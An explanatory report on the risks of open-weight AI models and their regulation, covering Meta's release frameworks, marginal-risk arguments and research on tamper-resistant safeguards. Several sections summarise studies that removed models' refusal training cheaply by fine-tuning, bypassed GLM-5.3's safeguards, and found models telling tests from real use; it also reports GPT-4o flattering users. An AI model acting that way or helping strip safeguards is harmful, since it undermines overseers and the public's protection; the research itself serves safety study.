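# Could later open-weight AI models such as new Llama generations cause serious harm, and how should a law treat them?

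## What is an open-weight model, and what became of Llama?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. The best-known early examples are the Llama language models, which Meta began releasing in February 2023. In the arguments over AI regulation in 2023 and 2024, many people on both sides accepted that the existing Llama models were not dangerous, but they disagreed about later ones. Some expected a future Llama to give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and wanted a law in place beforehand. Others thought the danger was speculative and feared that such a law would end open release.

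A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers inside that function, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the training text. The trained weights are stored in a file. If the developer keeps that file on its own servers, the model is closed, and other people can use it only through the developer's app or programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose file the developer publishes, so that anyone can "download, inspect, and modify" it (Fortune, 2026). People can now run even a large model at home. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and fits on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable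 US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, which changes its behaviour at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Developers fine-tune their own models to answer questions instead of just continuing a text, and to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to produce a derivative model, for example one that is better at legal drafting or one that answers requests the developer trained the original to refuse.

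Refusal training is a safeguard built into a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. Other safeguards run outside the model and are not included in the download, such as filters that check prompts and answers, identity checks, and limits on how much one account can ask. For that reason, Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training. Its model card, quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), also recommends that users add their own guardrails, but users can choose not to.

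A developer therefore gives up most of its control when it publishes the weights. The operator of a closed model can monitor incoming requests, suspend the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack, fix a weakness for all users at once, and shut the model down. Time drew this contrast between Meta's rivals, which can bar bad actors, and Meta, whose Llama anyone can run on their own machine. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version or take down its download page, but the copies people already have keep working. Meta offered the weights of the first Llama only to researchers who applied, but within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Hosting companies provide some oversight because they can turn customers away, but a determined user can run the model without one. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself, wrote in *A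 Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that release is irreversible.

Open weights also give users less than open source does, although Meta's executives and much of the press use the terms interchangeably. An open-source software licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, study it, change it and pass it on. Published weights usually come without the training data and training code. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* says that users can alter Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model of 2026, but do not get everything that went into making it. Licences often restrict use as well. According to Lambert's summary, the Muse Spark Open licence requires products to display the words "Built with Muse", companies making more than $20 million a month to get a separate licence, and every user to accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms extend to derivative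 models and even to the model's outputs. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Such a licence may influence a company with lawyers, but it seems unlikely to deter someone who already intends a crime.

### Training compute and the Llama generations

Lawmakers who want to cover future models need some way of saying which ones they mean, and many have reached for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. The usual estimate is

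C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which adds four.

For example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters*, that Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on around 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

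Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. Muse Spark Open activates 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, so training it took about a tenth as much computation per token as training the largest Llama 3.1, which has half as many parameters but uses all of them for every token.

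The table applies the formula to the parameter and token counts Meta gave for its larger Llama models. The totals are approximate and exclude later fine-tuning.

| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
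| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion (17 billion active) | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | announced April 2025, not released | about 2 trillion (288 billion active) | at least 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

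Compute grew about seventyfold in the seventeen months between Llama 1 and Llama 3.1. The two downloadable Llama 4 models used about a tenth as much as Llama 3.1, or less. Behemoth would have continued the increase. In a second podcast interview, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, Zuckerberg described it as Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier" (the most capable models in existence at a given time). By that account, every Llama released up to then had been behind the frontier.

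Compute can be a better guide to capability than size. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion. The formula gives them similar totals, 7.2 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ operations, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. But the formula doesn't account for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Verdict reported that Meta trained the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer this way, on outputs from its larger Muse Spark. The total for Muse Glimmer leaves out the compute that went into Muse Spark.

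### When Meta said it would withhold a model

In the April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg said that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built. If there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of", and Meta felt that opening the model would be irresponsible, it would keep the model closed. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what specific change in a Llama 4 or Llama 5 would have that effect. Zuckerberg named no test, saying that the question was hard to answer in the abstract. He pointed to the 18 or 19 categories of harm that Meta deals with on its social networks, and suggested that the decision would depend on which behaviours Meta could not mitigate.

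Patel then asked about mitigations that users could remove. If a model could look at a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow, and only fine-tuning stopped it from doing so, anyone with the weights could fine-tune that restriction away. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, and he agreed that people acting in bad faith would try. He mentioned leaving certain knowledge out of the training as one possible remedy, and added that a concentration of AI might be as dangerous as its spread. By his own criterion, Meta should withhold whatever it cannot mitigate. If users can remove the mitigations, that criterion would seem to rule out releasing a model with a seriously dangerous capability unless Meta found safeguards that fine-tuning could not undo. Zuckerberg did not go that far, and was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing its models for the foreseeable future.

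He sounded more guarded in July 2025. In a statement reported by Fortune (2025), he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He again gave no test for making that choice, but by then Meta had a written policy.

The Frontier AI Framework, which Meta (2025) adopted that February, sorted models into three levels according to what they would add to a set of catastrophic scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons:

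- Critical: the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the scenarios, and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would stop development.
- High: the model would give significant uplift, meaning that it would make an attacker much better at key steps without enabling the whole scenario. Meta would not release it unless mitigations brought the risk down to moderate.
- Moderate: the model would give no significant uplift. Meta could release it.

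A footnote conceded that the science of evaluation could not yet supply definitive numbers for uplift. The judgment lay with Meta's senior managers.

In April 2026, Meta replaced this policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework keeps the three levels and adds loss of human control over AI as a third area of risk. A model now rates as high if releasing it "could substantially contribute" to a scenario. The label on that level has softened from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", but, much as before, Meta must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

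Both versions count only outcomes that nobody could bring about with existing tools, but the 2026 version also makes a less visible change by excluding general-purpose AI from those tools. Under the older wording, someone could argue that each model already in circulation made it harder to call the next one dangerous, and the new wording rules out that argument.

The 2026 version also gives numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds it back until harder tests are complete; otherwise, it counts as moderate or lower. Breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, for example, would confirm the high rating. For biological weapons, the framework gives an illustrative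 standard under which the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40 per cent of the time under adversarial attack.

For an open-weight release, Meta commits to assuming that an attacker can retrain the model, and to training the model on dangerous subjects to find out how capable an attacker could make it. This is the right approach for weights that anyone can alter. The 40 per cent figure looks weak by comparison, because an attacker can ask again. Meta also leaves the list of attacks to the report on each model.

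Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to release a model. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported in August that an independent board would gain the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether releases meet them.

### What Meta opened and kept closed in 2026

Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data was contaminated with benchmark answers, and in 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The new group's first product, Muse Spark, was Meta's next big model after Llama 4. It was proprietary, which worried developers who had built on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

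Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026. It released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, under a licence that Chan (2026) described as "permissive" in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. It also promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2, but made no general commitment. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

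On October 12, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented as its most capable models, and offered access through its API. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Muse Spark 1.2 had been Meta's most advanced model on the market in August, but Meta had since released Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so in practice it was opening a model it had already surpassed.

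Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The new name suggests that Meta has revised the April policy again, so the numbers above may not be the ones it applied. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Releasing the model before the full report matters more than it would for a closed model, because Meta cannot withdraw published weights if outside readers find a flaw in the report.

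Lambert rates Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open-weight model by a clear margin, but places it behind two Chinese models: Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, and GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. It is roughly level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would rank above the best Western one. Lambert estimates that the October releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models by about half. He also finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, so Meta's releases may spread more widely than their ranking suggests. Still, the next open-weight model to surpass those available today is more likely to come from Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek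 than from Meta.

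## Why might a later version be dangerous when earlier ones were not?

People who thought the Llama models of 2023 and 2024 harmless, but wanted a law for their successors, relied on an argument that applies to any developer's open-weight models. It has four premises:

1. The best open-weight models become more capable with each generation, including at tasks that help people cause harm.
2. Publishing the weights gives those capabilities to everyone, with safeguards that users can remove.
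3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. At some level of capability, the uplift to attackers outruns society's defences.

If all four hold and developers keep publishing weights, some later release will do serious harm, and the last chance to prevent it is before its weights are published.

There is strong evidence that open models are becoming more capable. A new release may be no better than the one before, but older models stay available, so the best open model never gets worse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, puts the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In cybersecurity the lag is 6–7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Today's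 closed models therefore give a rough idea of what open models will be able to do next year. It is much harder to predict which dangerous skill will appear in which model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that researchers still have no theory for doing so.

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that not everyone can do this to the largest models, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. It adds that this barrier can fall quickly, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety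 organisation, wrote the framework with Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3 and calls itself Z.ai outside China.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but few dispute that it cannot take them back once it has released them. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

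The remaining claim, that uplift will outpace defences, is a conjecture for the gravest harms. Tse and colleagues give a fairly precise version of it. They compare the exposure that a release creates (where people run the model, who can get it, what it enables) with "societal resilience", the amount of harm a society can absorb. On this view, the same model can be acceptable in one year or country and unacceptable in another. But they offer no units for either exposure or resilience and recommend a "holistic judgment", so nobody can yet say how close exposure is to exceeding resilience.

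Open models have already crossed the threshold for one kind of harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found that people had used open image generators to make vast numbers of sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, and that defending against this looked difficult. This is serious for the victims, though far less severe than the mass casualties and economic damage at issue in the dispute over future Llamas. It is also some evidence against the assumption that defences always catch up.

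### The record of false alarms

Sceptics answer that they have heard such warnings before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, but released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It then released those in order of size, ending in November with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters.

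Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff watched the forums where disinformation and hate groups organise. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. The people talking about it showed little technical understanding, and most of the talk had died down by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the talk. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never materialised, and some researchers had regarded the affair as a publicity stunt from the start.

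Lambert raised a recent version of this objection. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could break into software, and in August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. Lambert wrote that more than a month later there was little public evidence that much had changed, and he argued that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October. He largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and he conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software.

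The usual reply is that a safe record is evidence only about the capabilities reached so far. Whether that is right depends on how the risk of one release relates to the risk of the next. Suppose every release carries the same unknown chance of disaster. Someone who starts with no opinion about that chance and sees five safe releases should put the risk of the sixth at 1 in 7, by Laplace's rule of succession. More safe releases would lower it further. Now suppose instead that capability rises through ten levels, one per release, and that danger is equally likely to begin at any of them. The first release has a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous. After five safe releases, only five levels are left where danger could begin, so the chance for the sixth rises to 1 in 5.

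Real releases mix the two. The ladder seems the better picture when a new model can do something its predecessor could not. In a test on vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts, The Decoder reports. The next model, Mythos Preview, produced 181, so the harmless record of Opus 4.6 would have been a poor guide to the risk from its successor.

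On its own, though, this reply could be used to excuse any number of failed predictions. A forecaster who thought danger began around GPT-2 was wrong, and deserves less trust about the next model. A warning therefore needs direct evidence about the model in question. OpenAI had little such evidence in 2019 beyond a worry about what people might do with fluent text. In 2026, Anthropic could point to thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

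GPT-2 is also weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. Solaiman and colleagues said that their monitoring could miss activity by states and sophisticated criminal groups. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model while OpenAI was still withholding its largest one, so we can learn little from the episode about what withholding can achieve when others cannot easily copy the model.

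### Whether defenders keep up

Another objection is that defenders will get better tools too, not just attackers. In the 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Zuckerberg argued that an attacker with a weaker AI will have less success against a system protected by a stronger one. He said open release lets banks, hospitals and governments upgrade quickly, as they do with open-source software.

But publishing a model gives attackers and defenders the same AI, so any advantage for defenders has to come from something else, such as a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. They had that time only because the leading model was closed and the open ones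 were months behind. If the first model to reach a dangerous capability were open-weight, defenders would have no head start. The objection is therefore a better argument for opening models after a delay than for opening them at once.

Defenders also have better access to their own systems. They can read private source code, watch for intrusions and run every new bug-finding tool before an attacker does. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard every way in. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

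Defenders who find a flaw first can lose that advantage if the repair reaches users late. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the original flaws from these fixes and, for about $1,000 of computing, built an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a web page. The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases. Faster updates are an obvious remedy, which is one reason for some optimism about software.

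Other targets are harder to repair than software. When Patel asked whether biological weapons might work differently, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure everything was like software security and that this was something to watch. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update, so defenders may know exactly what the threat is and still be unable to act in time.

### Marginal risk, step by step

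Much of the disagreement comes down to what people compare a new model with. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that the right quantity is marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. They set out six steps for assessing it and tried them on the automated search for software vulnerabilities:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they are lone hackers, small groups or states looking for flaws to exploit.
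2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, such as "fuzzers", which bombard a program with unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, put several layers of protection around a system, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In February 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since a provider cannot easily tell a criminal's bug hunt from a legitimate one.
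5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Language models were already improving fuzzers and helping to explain malicious code.
6. State the assumptions. In this case, defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

The analysis found that the marginal risk was low. The same six steps led to the opposite conclusion for sexualised images. Photoshop had long made such pictures possible, but a fine-tuned open model made it much easier for an unskilled person to produce one of a particular individual. Providers of closed image generators could enforce restrictions, but many open generators ran on a phone and could not be recalled. A single answer to whether open models are dangerous is therefore likely to be wrong for at least one kind of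 harm.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an added risk. People sometimes cite the paper as showing that open models are safe, which overstates its findings. Its conclusion that open models add little risk in vulnerability search depended on assumptions in the last step, and models like GLM-5.3 have made those assumptions harder to defend. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and cannot cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet.

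### When the baseline moves

The method has a further weakness when assessors apply it to successive releases, because each published model becomes part of the existing technology with which they compare the next. Suppose that ten releases each add 10 per cent to the risk left by the one before. Each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the original risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe would pass 2 per cent at the eighth release and reach 2.6 per cent at the tenth. If several companies publish in turn, each can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

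The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario. It recommended that companies or regulators first set the total risk they will tolerate, then judge each addition against it. Meta's decision in 2026 to leave other general-purpose AI out of its comparison has a similar effect. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but their framework also allows lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier advances, a model that would have needed the strictest checks one year could qualify for the lightest a year or two later. That is reasonable only if society's defences have improved by as much in that time.

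If each release raises the risk by 10 per cent and defences stay the same, the risk is about 2.6 times as high after ten releases. But defences may have improved. If improvements between releases cut the risk by 10 per cent each time, every cycle multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and after ten releases it is slightly lower than at the start.

A fixed ceiling on total risk also has problems. Once the models already in circulation have exceeded it, blocking another that adds no new risk would deprive people of its benefits without making anyone safer. Marginal risk is the right measure for a decision about a single model. A ceiling can limit the risk that builds up over a series of releases, but only if it is applied before the total reaches it. Applying it would also require an estimate of total risk, and assessors already struggle to agree on a baseline for marginal risk.

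### A worked example of an irreversible release

Because release is permanent, waiting to learn more first may be valuable. A simple calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how valuable. Suppose a model would yield 10 units of benefit a year for two years and then become obsolete. It has a probability p of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model leads to a loss of 400 units. The developer can release it now, or wait a year for a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and never flags a safe one.

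Releasing now brings 20 units of benefit and an expected loss of 400p:

Release now = 20 − 400p

If the developer waits, there are three possible outcomes. With probability 1 − p the model is safe, passes the test and yields 10 units in the year that remains. With probability 0.8p it is dangerous and the test catches it, so the developer withholds it and the result is zero. With probability 0.2p it is dangerous and passes anyway, which gives 10 units of benefit and the loss of 400. Adding these up:

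Wait = 10(1 − p) + 0.2p(10 − 400) = 10 − 88p

Waiting is better when 10 − 88p is greater than 20 − 400p, which is true when p is above 10/312, or about 3.2 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, releasing now is worth 16 units and waiting is worth about 9. If p is 5 per cent, releasing now is worth nothing and waiting is worth 5.6 units. If p is above about 11.4 per cent, the developer should not release even a model that has passed, because too many dangerous models pass.

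So a model that is probably harmless, with odds of more than 20 to 1 in its favour, can still be worth delaying. To see what drives this, write B for a year's benefit, L for the loss and s for the share of dangerous models that the test catches. The break-even probability is then

p = B / (s × (L − B))

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better when p exceeds |
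|---|---|
| No change | 3.2% |
| The loss is 4,000 | 0.3% |
| The wait is three months | 0.8% |
| The test also blocks 20% of safe models | 3.8% |
| The test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 6.4% |
| A rival has a 75% chance of releasing an equally dangerous model anyway | 14% |
| The developer can recall the model, which limits the loss to 40 | 42% |

The last row shows the effect of irreversibility alone. If the developer could withdraw the model after the first signs of trouble, and so avoid nine-tenths of the loss, it could reasonably accept a risk about thirteen times as high. A company with a closed model is in roughly this position, although a closed model can also do harm before anyone notices.

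The row about a rival probably matters most in practice. A developer gains little by holding back a model if someone else is about to publish the same capability, as happened with GPT-2. This mainly weakens the case for restraint by one company acting alone, though the rival's model would also supply some of the benefits, so less would be lost by waiting.

Nobody knows p for a real model, and real tests may catch fewer than 80 per cent of dangerous models. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a committee of Canadian MPs in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues write that models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a dangerous capability may go undetected until after release.

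The test also has to be able to change the developer's decision. Tse and colleagues write that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners, then more widely through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. That gave defenders some time, and the API preserved part of the benefit that a complete delay would have lost. Yet Fasano and colleagues, who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques usually got past the published model's safeguards. If a developer would publish whatever the result, s is zero, and a year of testing loses 10 units and gains nothing.

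## Can safeguards survive the release of the weights?

The case for acting before a release rests on the assumption that users can strip a model's safeguards. If a developer could publish a capable model that stayed safe whatever people did to it, that assumption would be false, and a law could require developers to use that method. Researchers have made progress towards such a model, mainly by changing what the model initially learns, but nobody has built one.

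### Why refusal training is shallow

A chat model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of its training. Safety training comes afterwards and changes how the model responds. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical paper, describes that generation's safety training. Meta trained the model to imitate safe answers to provocative prompts, then trained a second model to score answers for safety and used the scores as a reward. Meta also had the model generate answers under an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to answer the same way without the instruction.

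All of this teaches the model when to decline but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls the effect of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around capabilities that survive underneath. Someone who wants to undo refusal training therefore only has to stop the model from declining, which takes far less training than teaching it something dangerous.

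The Llama models provided early evidence that safety training can be removed at little cost. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 to cut the largest Llama 2 model's refusal rate to about 1 per cent on two sets of harmful requests, and the model kept its general abilities. Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in under an hour for less than $2.50.

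Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other teams had hardened against tampering. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and scored its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. The general-knowledge score matters because some altered models agree to everything but are no longer competent enough to help.

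Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may publish a less safe version without knowing it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness whenever their providers offer fine-tuning. It cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. It argues that restricting the distribution of weights does not address the underlying problem. Fine-tuning can indeed compromise closed models, but their providers can screen the training examples that customers submit and withdraw the altered model if screening fails, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Özcan,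 Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of copies of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss from which users have removed the safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If the trouble is that the knowledge survives underneath, a developer can try not to put it there. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full collection of text and others on a version without material related to biological threats. They filtered the text in two steps:

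1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the sensitive subjects. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. About 92 per cent of the main collection passed in this way.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, read the rest and discarded those it judged too close to the subject.

Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. The strictest version used no classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, including many harmless ones.

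The team tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did far worse on it than the unfiltered one, and the team observed no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. It then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

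Yet 300 million tokens is only about 0.055 per cent of what the models saw in pretraining, and the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the question set and its associated documents cost over $200,000 to build. The need for such data could stop an amateur, but it seems less likely to stop a state or a group with trained biologists. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

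Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding a second defence, called circuit breaking, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. One reply is that a person who already has the document can read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues add that human experts are better than novices at finding and using such documents, and that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test on large models. If so, a filtered model would still be less helpful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, even with access to the documents.

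Filtering the training data appears to work for precise facts that come from a small part of the text. It has done poorly against general tendencies, such as producing abuse, which a model can pick up from almost any part of the text. Cybersecurity may be the hardest case, because most of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and defend it. Filtering it out could produce a model that few programmers would want.

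Filtering individual tokens from training data can remove more of a dangerous subject than filtering whole documents, while losing less of the other material. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their filter could remove a medical sentence from an article about farming and keep the rest. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth, and both effects grew with model size. The token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers a common worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

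However, the factor of 7,000 measures the model's lack of medical ability before anyone attacks it. Filtering's advantage under attack was much smaller. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text for the token-filtered model as for a model that had "unlearned" medicine after pretraining, and only 1.5 times as much for a document-filtered model.

### Training weights to resist change

The other approach accepts that attackers will retrain the model and tries to make the retraining slow. An attacker starts from the published weights θ₀ and repeats the step

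θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where L measures how badly the model performs the harmful task, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The defender looks for weights that behave normally in ordinary use but need as many of these steps as possible before L becomes small.

Researchers have tried several ways of finding them. Some methods simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights until the simulated attacker makes little progress. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes a harmful subject, while keeping its activity on other subjects the same. A third group of methods makes L curve more steeply around the published weights. Large steps then overshoot, so the attacker has to take smaller ones. If the curvature is a hundred times greater, the largest usable step is about a hundred times smaller.

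These methods have a poor record. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best of them withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) devised a method that provably slows ordinary fine-tuning. They then proved that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo it and a broad class of similar methods, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

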